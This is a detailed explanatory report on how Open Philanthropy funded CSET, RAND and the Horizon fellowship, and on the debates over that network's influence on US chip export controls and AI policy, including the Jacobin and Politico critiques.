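# Open Philanthropy's funding of CSET, RAND and Horizon fellows in US AI policy

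## The grants to CSET, RAND and Horizon, 2019 to 2025

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is an American foundation and one of the largest private funders of work on the risks of artificial intelligence. From 2019 it funded a large share of Washington's expertise on AI and national security. Its main grantees were the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University; RAND, a large research institute that works mostly for government; and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. People from these institutions took part in US decisions on chip exports and AI regulation, and from 2023 journalists and politicians began to ask how much influence the funding gave Open Philanthropy.

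Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former journalist. Their foundation, Good Ventures, created Open Philanthropy with GiveWell, which searches for cost-effective charities. Open Philanthropy's staff investigate and recommend grants, and Good Ventures usually pays out the money, so the same grants often appear in both organisations' records.

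Open Philanthropy is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Much of the movement's money goes to global health, but part of the movement prioritizes catastrophic risks, including those from AI. This is often because of longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists can justify spending a great deal of money to reduce even an unlikely existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects), because so many future lives depend on avoiding it.

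### Why a funder worried about AI chose national security

The first large grant, $55 million over five years, went to Georgetown in January 2019 to launch CSET. In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected AI to benefit society on the whole but saw risks from accidents and deliberate misuse. It also expected demands for government action to become more frequent if research kept moving quickly, and thought such action could do great good or great harm depending on details that were hard to foresee in 2019. This is an argument for funding well-informed advisers before governments make those decisions, and it does not commit Open Philanthropy to any particular law.

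Open Philanthropy had a more specific reason for choosing national security advisers. It agreed with *Technology Roulette*, a report by former Secretary of the Navy Richard Danzig, that officials in defence and foreign policy often concentrate too much on technological superiority. It had also paid for outreach about the report. Danzig argues that superiority is not the same as security, because a country can lead in a technology and still suffer its accidents and its "emergent effects", which come from a whole system and can't be found in any one component. His example is the First World War. For AI, Open Philanthropy was concerned about arms races, and about first strikes by states that fear losing their weapons if they wait. It thought that a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make such dangers much worse.

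The foundation hoped to make the national security world more cautious about AI, and it chose people that world already trusted. This aim is slightly at odds with the research for which CSET later became best known, on export controls to hold back China's chip industry.

Open Philanthropy also listed what could go wrong. Advice might be premature, since the benefits and risks of advanced AI were still speculative. Heavy government involvement, "especially regulation", might come too early and do harm, and CSET might cause this by drawing attention to the subject. Despite this early concern, critics later described the foundation as a force behind AI regulation. Open Philanthropy also noted that any new centre faces unexpected problems and that CSET depended heavily on its director. It made the grant anyway under its "hits-based" approach, which accepts many failures for the sake of a few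 large successes.

All this comes from Open Philanthropy's own account, which CSET's staff reviewed before publication. The defence, intelligence and policy figures who vouched for the director spoke on background, so outsiders cannot check what they said.

### Jason Matheny and the CSET grants

Jason Matheny became CSET's founding director in 2019. He had worked for years in global health and co-founded New Harvest, a nonprofit that supports research on meat grown from cells. He later led the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the US intelligence community. While directing CSET, he also served on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created in 2018. He worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and then became president of RAND.

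Open Philanthropy believed that Matheny broadly shared its interest in "cost-effective ways of doing as much good as possible", which is close to a definition of effective altruism. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy. Most of the others Open Philanthropy named on the founding team had conventional Washington careers. William Hannas had been the lead China science analyst at a CIA unit, Michael Sulmeyer had directed cyber policy planning at the Pentagon, and Jamie Baker had been chief judge of the military's highest court.

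In January 2021 Open Philanthropy added $8 million in general support. Matheny left two months later. The foundation had written in 2019 that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. In August 2021, five months after his departure and with Dewey Murdick as director, it recommended another $38.92 million over three years, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. The three grants total $101.92 million.

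Open Philanthropy's grant record lists the 2021 grant to CSET as $38.92 million, but press accounts often give $42 million. The higher figure comes from CSET, which said in announcing the new agreement that its main funder had increased its grant by $42 million, for a total of more than $100 million from 2019 to 2025. Neither the announcement nor the grant record explains the difference of about $3 million. The total exceeds $100 million with either figure.

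CSET publishes its donors in bands by amount given, so Open Philanthropy's share of its budget is hard to determine exactly. In *CSET*, an interview with Murdick for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Jordan Schneider said that the "vast majority" of the centre's money came from Open Philanthropy, and Murdick did not dispute it. CSET's *Funding Policy* lists Open Philanthropy as the only donor above $10 million. Six donors, including the Hewlett Foundation, the Musk Foundation and Google's charitable arm, gave between $1 million and $10 million, and the rest gave less. As a rough estimate, Open Philanthropy's $101.92 million is about 61% of the total if every other donor gave the most that its band allows, and about 93% if every other donor gave the least. This assumes that the bands count all gifts since 2019 and that Open Philanthropy made only the three grants. Any further grant would raise its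 share.

Murdick told Schneider that CSET was independent because its funders had a say in its broad priorities but had no editorial control over its research and did not review its hiring. At that time CSET also refused money from companies and governments, so that it could answer questions without a paying client in mind. In its announcement of the 2021 agreement, CSET argued that long, unrestricted funding makes researchers freer, because they can follow important topics without having to deliver short-term products to anyone. Schneider partly agreed, saying that a think tank funded by many cheques of $100,000 to $500,000 struggles to fund anything unusual, while CSET could let one analyst, Saif Khan, spend years on the semiconductor supply chain. But Schneider also told Murdick that "it's a different dynamic" when one person writes the cheque.

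Although the firewall addresses the charge that a donor edits reports, it does not really address Schneider's point. A funder of this size decides whether the centre exists and which field it studies, and it can do both without reading a draft.

CSET has since widened its sources of funding. The donors it now names include Apple, Microsoft, Scale AI and the US government's National Science Foundation. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, is listed in the lowest band (under $15,000). Staff must disclose outside interests that might overlap with their work, and managers can require them to withdraw from a project.

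### The gifts to RAND

RAND had received money from the same donors long before Matheny arrived. In 2014 Good Ventures awarded it $103,000 to study marijuana legalisation in Vermont, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont*. This was an ordinary research grant, with a named lead researcher, a set subject and a deadline set by state law.

The AI gifts had different terms. In April 2023, less than a year after Matheny took over, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million "to be spent at RAND President Jason Matheny's discretion". The money belongs to RAND but isn't tied to an agreed project. Matheny decides which of RAND's programmes receive it, and Open Philanthropy then reports what he chose. He put the first gift into a training programme in technology policy and a fund for research on emerging technology and security. Open Philanthropy attributed its confidence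 in him to his record at IARPA, at CSET and in the White House. Because it knew his judgement, it had little need to specify the work.

Five more such gifts followed. The largest, $10.5 million in October 2023, was for the same two purposes plus RAND's graduate school and "a new research center focused on China studies", according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. RAND received $2.5 million for training and research in April 2024, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)*. Open Philanthropy also reported a gift of $5 million, apparently the "July 2024 support" mentioned in its later entries. At some point after that, it gave $6 million, which Matheny assigned to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. The last gift, $2.5 million in May 2025, was again partly for the China centre, according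 to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*.

The six gifts total $32 million. The published lists of uses are incomplete and give no breakdown, so outsiders cannot tell how much went to the China centre. RAND's revenue is hundreds of millions of dollars a year, most of it from government, so the gifts mattered far less to RAND as a whole than the Georgetown grants did to CSET. They could still matter a great deal to the programmes Matheny chose.

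A separate gift of $14 million, also at Matheny's discretion, paid for RAND's work on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. It came from a different Open Philanthropy team and is not part of the $32 million for AI. The two amounts total $46 million, which includes the biosecurity and pandemic work as well as AI.

### How the Horizon fellowship works

Horizon grew out of a hiring problem at CSET, which Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist on CSET's launch team, described in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Many applicants knew the technology well but had never worked in policy, so hiring them was risky. It was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. Zwetsloot wanted to give technical people a way into policy work. He had never run a nonprofit and had no legal charity to receive donations, so Open Philanthropy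 agreed to house the project for a trial period.

The first round was named after its funder, as the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship. Open Philanthropy sought people interested in the long-term effects of AI, biosecurity and related technologies on society, with applications due in September 2021. Candidates had to write a short statement of motivation explaining how their interests and plans aligned with Open Philanthropy's goals. The organisers told prospective applicants that they would look for sufficient alignment with the foundation's longtermist priorities. Fellows who wanted a second term needed the agreement of both Open Philanthropy and their host.

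Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the relationship was "really hands-off" from the beginning and that he ran the project independently. That may well be true of the daily work, but in the first year the selection criteria explicitly included agreement with the funder's priorities, and the funder had a formal say in renewals.

The first cohort had 15 fellows, and Open Philanthropy put the cost at $2,869,940. That is about $191,000 per fellow, though the sum also covered grants to some of the hosts and the cost of running the programme. Ten fellows went to think tanks (one to CSET), three to federal agencies and two to the Senate. Ten worked on AI and five on biosecurity. One of the Senate fellows, Max Katz, an astrophysicist who had worked for Nvidia, joined the office of Senator Martin Heinrich. According to Open Philanthropy, he also supported the Senate AI Caucus there.

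Horizon became a separate nonprofit in 2022 and spent $2.66 million in its first year of independence. Open Philanthropy gave it launch grants, but Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2023 that Horizon now had to raise money from a wide range of sources. Its other supporters by then included the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a listing built from tax filings, also shows $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund in 2022.

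Horizon's largest grants listed for 2024 are $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable, according to Grantable. Both organisations manage donor-advised funds, which let people give without being named in the recipient's list of donors, so the filings do not show how much Horizon still relies on its first funder. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon takes no policy positions, leaves the agenda to fellows and hosts, and refuses money from donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes.

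The process has changed little since the first round. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces Horizon's call for its 2027 cohort:

1. **Selection.** Applicants answer written questions, sit interviews, supply references and do a short paid work test. They need expertise in a technology but no experience in policy.
2. **Training.** From January to March the cohort studies part-time and remotely how the federal government works and how to write for it, and then meets for a weekend in Washington.
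3. **Matching.** Fellows choose which offices to approach. Horizon makes introductions and prepares them for interviews, and the host decides whom to accept.
4. **Placement.** Fellows work full-time for 12 months, or six for junior fellows, with a possible second term. The host directs and supervises the work, and Horizon pays the salary.

Junior fellows, who can go only to think tanks, earn $78,000 a year. Fellows earn $130,000, and a new senior grade starts at $190,000. All three grades also receive $17,000 towards benefits. In 2023 junior fellows earned $70,000 and fellows $105,000, and Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon did not want to pay so much that it attracted people who would refuse a government salary afterwards.

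Press accounts have cited the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970 to explain how a private body can pay someone who works in a federal agency or in Congress. The Act lets a federal agency borrow staff from state and local governments, universities and certain nonprofits, including those that provide research or advice to governments as a principal function. An assignment lasts up to two years, and the agency can extend it by two more. The borrowed person may stay on the home employer's payroll, and the agency may repay all, some or none of the cost. Federal rules on conduct and conflicts of interest apply during the assignment.

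The explanation does not fit the text of the law in the case of Congress. The Act defines a "federal agency" to include executive agencies, the military departments, the courts and certain legislative bodies, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. It also lets the government's personnel office add "similar agencies", but it does not name the offices of senators and representatives, or the committees. Fellows there work under House and Senate rules for fellows with outside pay. Other programmes had placed fellows in Congress before Horizon existed, and Open Philanthropy cited two of them as models: TechCongress and the science fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

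The cohorts have grown from the original 15. Horizon's job advertisement *Senior Program Associate* lists more than 80 placements since 2022 and a further 35 fellows for 2026, its largest group so far. In the call reproduced by Binghamton University, Horizon says that over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time jobs in policy and government. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, had earlier put the figure at 100% of those who had finished. Its evaluation, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, said it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence, though fellows interviewed for it said that Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service. Neither figure separates government jobs from think tank jobs or compares alumni with similar applicants who did not get a place, some of whom would have ended up in Washington anyway.

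## CSET and the chip export controls on China, 2019 to 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the means of making them. CSET researchers had been calling for some of these controls since 2020, and by October 2022 several former CSET staff held White House jobs in technology and national security. The rule is therefore the best test of whether Open Philanthropy's money affected policy on China.

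### What the rule restricted

The Bureau of Industry and Security, a part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports of sensitive goods, issued the rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, in 2022. It required companies to get a licence to send China certain high-performance chips, or computers containing them, and the Bureau would usually refuse. The requirement also covered many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology or software.

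The Bureau placed extra restrictions on supercomputers, which it defined as systems capable of at least 100 petaflops (100 million billion calculations per second) in high-precision arithmetic, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less. It also tightened the rules for 28 Chinese organisations already on its Entity List, a register of foreign bodies to which exports need a licence. These included seven national supercomputing centres and the facial-recognition companies SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu.

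Other provisions aimed to stop China from making such chips itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security controlled exports of some advanced manufacturing equipment. It also required a licence for any item in its jurisdiction that an exporter knew was going to an advanced Chinese chip factory. According to its press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), this covered factories making logic chips with three-dimensional transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, DRAM memory at 18 nanometres or less, or flash memory with 128 layers or more. The Bureau would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories and decide case by case for those owned by multinationals.

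The rule also required "US persons" (American citizens, permanent residents and companies) to get a licence before supporting the development or production of advanced chips at such factories. Earlier rules had generally applied only to US persons who knew they were contributing to a prohibited use. The Bureau argued that this was now hard to know, because China deliberately removes barriers between its civilian and military industries.

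The Bureau of Industry and Security gave military and human rights reasons for the controls. It said China was using advanced computing to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, to speed up military decisions and to monitor its citizens. In its statement of reasons, the bureau did not mention accidents with advanced AI, a concern that was among Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding CSET.

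### What CSET's researchers had proposed

CSET began advising the Commerce Department on export controls in January 2019, the month of its founding grant. The department had asked in November 2018 for public comment on controlling exports of emerging technologies, including AI. CSET's reply, *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2019), dated 10 January, warned of substantial security risks if democracies lost their lead in AI.

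Carrick Flynn, a CSET researcher who later ran for Congress, developed the argument in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Flynn considered what a government might control and rejected most of the options. Flynn argued that general-purpose AI software was mostly free online already, so controls would hurt American companies and researchers without stopping its spread, and that existing rules already covered software and data with specific military uses.

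Flynn put the American share of the world market for chipmaking equipment at 47%, Japan's at 30% and the Netherlands' at 17%. The equipment was also hard to copy or steal. For example, a single firm made the kind of photolithography machine Flynn described, which prints circuits onto silicon. It made a few dozen a year, at $116 million each. If democracies withheld such equipment, China would have to keep buying its AI chips from them, which would let them influence how it used AI.

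Flynn opposed broad controls on the chips themselves, at least until stronger equipment controls were in place. He wanted controls on chips only for particular dangerous uses and users. The brief gave the example of the Chinese supercomputer TaihuLight. American export controls stopped Intel from supplying processors, so China used processors of its own design. Within a year and a half TaihuLight was the fastest computer in the world, and the Chinese chip industry had earned money and experience that would otherwise have gone to Intel.

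Saif Khan, CSET's semiconductor specialist, worked on the same idea. He and Flynn wrote a paper in April 2020, and in its description of the paper CSET calls it strategically useful to have China "remain reliant" on democracies for the best chips. Khan's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a CSET paper from January 2021, recommended export controls to keep China from building its own capacity. It called the foreign equipment, materials and design software that China needed "chokepoints", because only the United States and its allies could supply them. In China Tech Threat's *Summarizing CSET on Security Without Collateral Damage*, Khan told the campaign group that policymakers should aim controls narrowly and limit their side effects.

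Matheny and Khan made the case more briefly to Congress. In *Machines, Artificial Intelligence, & the Workforce*, Matheny (2020) told the House Budget Committee that the US and its allies should enforce joint controls on chipmaking equipment. This was one part of the last of his four points, and he spent more time on immigration, research funding and the benefits of AI. In *Advancing Effective U.S. Policy for Strategic Competition with China*, Khan (2021) made the same recommendation to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and added that the US should tightly control exports to human rights abusers, including Chinese companies using AI for surveillance.

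The table compares Flynn's brief and the two testimonies with the rule.

| Subject | CSET staff, 2020–21 | Rule of October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Flynn, Matheny and Khan wanted strict controls. Matheny and Khan wanted allies to take part | New controls on equipment, and on any item for advanced Chinese chip factories |
| Advanced AI chips | Flynn opposed broad controls without stronger equipment controls | A licence for all sales to China above a performance threshold, with refusal the norm |
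| Military and repressive users | Flynn and Khan favoured targeted controls | Tighter controls on supercomputers and 28 listed organisations |
| Work by US persons | No proposal | A licence to support advanced chip production in China |
| General AI software | Flynn opposed controls | No new controls |

The rule matches the recommendations most closely on equipment controls, which all three recommended. On chips, the rule went well beyond Flynn's recommendation but did not flatly contradict it. Flynn objected that China would respond to a ban by making its own chips, and the rule was also meant to prevent that.

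The rule was also less multilateral than Matheny and Khan had advised. Commerce consulted allies beforehand, but the Bureau of Industry and Security described its new chip control as unilateral and said it would adopt a joint one if other countries agreed. According to Flynn's figures, more than half the equipment market was outside the United States, so American rules alone could not close it to China. In November 2025 Dean Ball (2025), a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, told Congress that the equipment controls still had "large gaps".

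### From CSET to the White House

Matheny worked on technology and national security in the White House until June 2022, about four months before the rule appeared. Khan joined the National Security Council staff as director for technology and national security in April 2021, a few weeks after testifying. Ben Buchanan, who had studied AI and cybersecurity at CSET, and Tarun Chhabra, who had co-written a CSET paper on alliances, also moved to the White House. Chhabra became the council's coordinator for technology and national security, according to ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*.

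These jobs gave them the opportunity to shape the controls. The best evidence that they used it comes from WIRED, which traced the key work to several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. Matheny, Chhabra and Buchanan were among them, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. This is stronger evidence than a match between someone's old publications and new job title, but it is second-hand, and Transformer is wrong about part of the rule. It lists model weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model) as restricted in October 2022, but they are not in Commerce's nine-point summary.

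The documented record on Khan consists of the CSET papers, the testimony and the National Security Council job. As the council's semiconductor specialist, Khan probably had some involvement in the largest semiconductor decision of the period, but the published rule does not show what Khan, Buchanan or Chhabra wrote or argued for inside government. The rule lists Eileen Albanese, who ran the Commerce office for national security and technology transfer controls, as the contact for questions about licences.

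Officials who had not come from CSET were publicly responsible for the policy. Alan Estevez, the under secretary in charge of the Bureau, told the Senate banking committee in July 2022 that he was conducting "a complete review" of chip exports to China, according to International Business Times' *Biden Administration Reviewing China Chip Export Policies, Official Says*. Matheny had left the White House by then, although preparatory work could have started earlier. Estevez and an assistant secretary, Thea Rozman Kendler, defended the controls when they came out. A committee of several departments, including State, Defense and Energy, also had to approve the changes for the 28 listed organisations.

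The government had already been trying to strengthen its controls on advanced chips since 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, and Ball credits President Trump with identifying chipmaking equipment as an issue in 2019. The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, recommended controls to protect American and allied advantages in chipmaking equipment, as the lawyer Hdeel Abdelhady notes. Matheny was a member of the commission, so it is not fully independent evidence, but its other members and the officials who acted before CSET had published anything show that the idea had support well outside the centre.

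### Did longtermists steer the policy?

In May 2023, Jacob Davis wrote in *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*, an article in the socialist magazine Jacobin, that public documents showed longtermists to be "key players" in the decision to impose the chip export controls. Other commentators had attributed the controls to protectionists and people already hostile to China. Davis thought they had missed a group motivated by fear of advanced AI in authoritarian hands.

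Davis based the argument on careers and texts. Matheny had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied existential risk, before running CSET and joining the White House. Flynn had also worked at the institute. Khan published repeatedly in favour of controls and then joined the National Security Council. Davis also pointed to Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce official who joined CSET in February 2022 and later praised the rule before Congress. Davis found that the government's stated reasons resembled CSET's writing.

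Davis was right about the shared aims. Flynn, Matheny and Khan said publicly that they wanted to keep China dependent on foreign chip technology, and the rule pursued a similar goal. There is also good evidence that CSET and its staff advised the government. CSET wrote to the Commerce Department, its staff testified to Congress, and some of them then took jobs that involved advising on such questions.

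The case for authorship of the controls is much weaker. Davis noted that advice on such controls would have fallen within Matheny's duties, but a job description does not show what advice Matheny gave or whether anyone followed it. Davis also treated Wolf's explanation of why the Bureau of Industry and Security had skipped advance public comment as a sign of inside knowledge. But the Bureau had published essentially the same explanation in the rule itself, which said the matter was too urgent for prior notice and comment.

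The resemblance in language is not good evidence either. Davis singled out a passage about supercomputers and weapons design, including nuclear weapons. But the Bureau had used very similar reasoning in February 2015, four years before CSET existed, when it put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List because of supercomputers "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". Flynn's brief, by contrast, is mainly about supply chains, American competitiveness and human rights.

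Davis's first article ended with the weaker claim that longtermists had at least approved of the policy and followed it closely, even if they had not produced it. In February 2024, Davis went further in Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, writing that the controls gave every sign of being "carefully directed" by CSET. The evidence supports something in between. People from CSET helped make the case for equipment controls and probably helped turn it into policy, but once in government they worked for the president. Nothing published shows that CSET directed them, let alone that Open Philanthropy did, and Open Philanthropy had said it wanted less single-minded pursuit of technological superiority.

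The word "longtermist" is also too broad in this argument. Davis applied it to Schmidt, who chaired the AI commission. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion named after the first article, *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*, several commenters objected that Schmidt had never endorsed longtermism and seemed more interested in the US developing AI first. Others replied that he worried publicly about existential risk from AI and funded related causes. If the label covers anyone who worries about dangerous AI and wants the US to stay ahead, it will fit many officials with no connection to Open Philanthropy.

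One commenter in that thread rejected much of Davis's account of the economic damage from the controls but agreed that CSET was a "major contributor" to them. The commenter gave no source for the claim, so it is evidence of little more than what one person in the movement believed.

### Was the network hawkish on China?

Effective altruists disagree about this, and argued about it in a forum thread that Ben_West started after a congressional commission published a report that several commenters read as a call for an AI arms race. One commenter had heard that a substantial part of the policy community around Open Philanthropy had been "quite hawkish for many years", and asked Matheny and others to clarify their positions. The commenter described the claim as mostly rumour and put the chance that it was true at about 50%, so it is weak evidence of what anyone privately thought.

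Another participant, Dicentra, remembered CSET under Matheny as "very anti-escalatory towards China". Dicentra said that CSET's early research corrected exaggerated beliefs in Washington about Chinese progress in AI, and that effective altruists helped because they thought such fears made an arms race more likely. Habryka replied that the export controls were "a pretty central example of hawkishness", since everything Habryka had read about them was about beating China. But Habryka credited Helen Toner, one of CSET's founders, with writing against hawkish views of China.

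CSET's published work supports parts of both accounts. Matheny told Congress in 2020 that by most measures the US led the world in AI, and that "imitating China is not a winning strategy". Khan was more alarmed about semiconductors, warning that China could become the largest manufacturer and change the balance of global security. Yet the same testimony called for working with China to build confidence and "avoid races to the bottom" in AI safety. Davis found this paradoxical, but a government can refuse to sell a rival sensitive equipment and still negotiate with it about accidents, as the US and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War.

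Not all CSET staff defended the controls afterwards. Hanna Dohmen and Jacob Feldgoise of CSET wrote *The Limits of the China Chip Ban* for Foreign Affairs with the political scientist Charles Kupchan.

Part of the dispute comes from using "hawkish" both for slowing China's AI development by denying it chips and equipment, and for racing China by developing American AI faster. Someone afraid of dangerous AI might support the first and oppose the second, hoping that a longer lead would give American developers time to be careful. Dicentra thought that some supporters of the controls reasoned this way, and liked that the controls set China back without necessarily speeding up the US.

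The distinction is useful but less clear in practice. The controls were confrontational even if Washington spent no more on AI. *A Seismic Shift*, an analysis by CSIS, another Washington think tank, quotes the controls' purpose as "to degrade their ability to try to catch up with us". China could respond by spending more on its own chips, as Flynn had warned in 2020. A longer lead makes AI safer only if American companies use the time to be more careful, which export controls do not require.

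CSET's leaders also wanted to do more than slow China down. In the testimony where he called for equipment controls, Matheny asked Congress to buy computing power for smaller AI companies, admit more foreign scientists and engineers, and rebuild chip manufacturing at home. He also asked for federal money for AI safety and testing, but much of what he proposed would have helped the United States develop AI faster.

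## The Politico reports and the replies, 2023 to 2024

On 13 October 2023, the news outlet Politico began a series of articles about Open Philanthropy's network in Washington with Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). The article was about existential risk and AI licensing, a proposal to require companies to get government permission to develop the most advanced AI systems. Bordelon did not discuss China or the chip export controls, over which Jacobin had attacked the network five months earlier.

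Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the majority leader's three main deputies on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed AI licensing with Senator Josh Hawley, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

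Bordelon reported that the fellows in Congress appeared to be directly involved in writing AI bills. An Open Philanthropy web page listed "drafting legislation" among their future duties, and photographs showed fellows from the Rounds and Heinrich offices at a closed Senate forum on AI in September. But Bordelon did not identify any bill or clause that a fellow had written.

The offices that replied played down the fellows' influence. Heinrich's spokesperson said the senator decided policy and the fellow always worked under senior staff. Young's fellow, a biosecurity specialist, had "limited involvement" in AI policy, according to the senator's spokesperson. The Commerce Committee's fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which includes AI research provisions, and the committee had since hired the fellow full-time. Rounds's office did not respond. Blumenthal's spokesperson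 would not say whether the fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

Horizon and Open Philanthropy told Bordelon that they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. But in a recruitment document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interests in "global catastrophic risks". It also wrote that it valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect any particular worldview. The denial may be literally true, since people can be interested in these risks without holding a particular belief about them. Still, the 2021 call for the first round asked applicants how their plans aligned with Open Philanthropy's goals, which is a kind of screening.

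### Attention to present harms

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that the network's focus on existential risk would steer lawmakers away from harms AI was already causing, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the warnings about existential risk "speculative science fiction". He also argued that Congress has very little attention to give to technology, so the choice of subject matters a great deal if it acts on AI only once before moving on.

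RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, answered that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside AI's other effects. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said that Open Philanthropy funded many people who did not particularly share its concerns about catastrophe. CSET's spokesperson said that some of its researchers emphasised real-world harms. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, said in Bordelon's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, published in late December, that people had once derided the foundation's work on pandemics as speculative too, and that when COVID emerged the foundation wished it had done more sooner.

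Hiday's answer is reasonable for researchers, but Venkatasubramanian was talking about legislators, who have less time. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat influential on AI, gave the complaint some support when he told Bordelon that very few of the people warning about existential threats also asked for rules on biased facial recognition.

The critics also had access to Congress. Venkatasubramanian had testified alongside Matheny at a Senate hearing in March (U.S. Senate 2023), and Raji attended the Senate's AI forum in September. Some lawmakers agreed with them, including Representative Valerie Foushee, who told a House hearing in October that existential risks "should not be elevated over" concrete problems such as bias and privacy.

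### Licensing and the ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

Raji also objected that only some companies would be able to meet the terms of a licence, so licensing would entrench the existing leaders. These included OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, which both had ties to Open Philanthropy. Bordelon listed the following ties as of October 2023:

- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016.
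- Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.
- Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive, sat on the boards of both Asana and OpenAI.
- Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021.
- Luke Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's senior programme officer for AI governance and policy, was one of Anthropic's four board members.
- Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive and then its director of AI strategy, was the husband of Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and a former roommate of its chief executive, Dario Amodei.
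- Matheny had joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a five-member body that helps to oversee the company, in September 2023.

Levine said that the OpenAI grant had paid for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Hiday said that RAND had reviewed Matheny's seat on the trust for conflicts of interest and called him a "financially disinterested trustee".

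Levine also disputed the economics, writing that rules for the most advanced models would impose costs on rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and give an advantage to smaller developers whose less dangerous systems did not need to comply. But Levine and Raji were talking about different competitors. A start-up with a modest model benefits if only its large rivals need a licence, whereas one trying to match OpenAI's best model would need the same licence and have less money to spend on getting it. Licensing could therefore protect the leading companies from their most serious challengers, even if most of the industry were exempt.

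That would not make the funders' motives selfish. The companies disagreed about licensing. Altman had urged Congress to adopt it, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said in June 2023 that it "looks like picking winners". The economist Robin Hanson, a former effective altruist, told Bordelon that many in the movement think a few closely watched companies are safer than a large number of them. People who believe this might accept a concentrated industry even if they earned nothing from it. In an interview for Ben Schreckinger's Politico newsletter *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), Bordelon said that even critics thought most effective altruists sincerely believed in the danger.

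### Fellows and their funder's interests

Tim Stretton, who worked on congressional oversight at the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, thought that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. He also thought they should not draft laws or brief lawmakers on subjects where their backers could gain. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought that paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask where the money came from. He compared it to a pro-Israel lobby using a nominally separate foundation to supply congressional offices with foreign policy experts.

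Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policy goals or direct fellows to particular offices. Levine said that Open Philanthropy "did not play an active role" in screening, training or placing fellows, even while it housed the programme. That claim is hard to reconcile fully with the first round's rules, which gave the foundation a say in whether fellows could stay for a second term.

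Skaggs's charge of concealment is only partly right. Horizon's website listed where the fellows worked and showed that Blumenthal's fellow had come from OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy had published its grant for the first cohort. But Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy, and Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent since that first grant.

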